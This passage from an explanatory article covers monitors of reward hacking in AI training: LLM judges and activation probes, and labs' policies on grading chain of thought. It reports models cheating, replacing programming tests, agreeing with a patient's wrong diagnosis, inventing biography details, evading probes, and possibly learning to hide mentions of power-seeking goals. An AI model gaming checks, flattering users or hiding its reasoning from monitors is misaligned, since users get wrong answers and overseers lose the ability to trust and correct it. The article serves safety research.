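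A more capable judge also helped. The model solved 19.4% of the problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B, although all the judges had performed similarly on a fixed test before training. Reasoning before the verdict made Qwen3 235B a better judge but GLM 5.1 a worse one. A company choosing a verifier for training would therefore need to test candidates against an agent that adapts to them.

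With probes, dropping flagged answers from training worked better than penalizing them because the model no longer shifted its representations, but it still found ways of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. With judges, dropping the answers worked no better than penalizing them. Easier training problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor, probably because the model could get more reward from honest work. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in 60% of runs on the easiest set and in all runs on the hardest.

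Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in two other tasks. In a medical chat, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Compared with no monitor, the improved judge reduced this behaviour by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task, the model gained points by inventing details. The original judge had no effect on this behaviour, while the improved one reduced it by 86.2 points. An improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had been trained on other data and recognised about 30% of the inventions that emerged.

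Another remedy is to judge what the agent did as well as what it proposed. Yu's separate count of successful attacks shows how this can expose evasion that the gate's own figures wouldn't show. But the programming tests that the model learned to replace were also outcome checks. An outcome check is useful in training only if the agent can't alter it. For the branch deletion, that means reading the server's record from an account the agent can't use and comparing it with what the user permitted.

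### What laboratories let their graders see

OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading a model's chain of thought. In September 2026 it published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they specify that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

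OpenAI has not always kept to this policy. Graders could see the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, during part of their training. OpenAI says it found no clear loss in how well monitors could read these models' reasoning, but it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would eventually do damage.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, largely accepts this in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It says that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had, but that the evidence could miss changes in rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one in a thousand of those runs, and the grader marked it down each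 time, the grader would have penalised only about 15 runs in every million. Training at this scale might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, without changing the overall measure of readable reasoning. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

Anthropic has also accidentally let graders see its models' reasoning, more than once. According to Redwood's review, graders could see the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In an earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood criticised Anthropic's procedures but noted that the company's safety claims did not rely much on readable reasoning. Redwood also praised OpenAI in that post for apparently avoiding the problem, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to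 tell what a company's graders see.

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes only the direct pressure on it. Redwood points out that training on outputs can also change the reasoning, and that later models can pick up habits from the outputs of earlier ones. However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it measures monitorability both during training and before deployment.

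For actions and outputs, however, the September guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalize models that try to exploit their test environments, which is close to what Wong and colleagues tested. OpenAI also runs separate monitors during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls and any available reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. These monitors can be an independent check on training only if their alarms don't also lower the model's reward, and Help Net Security does not report whether they do.
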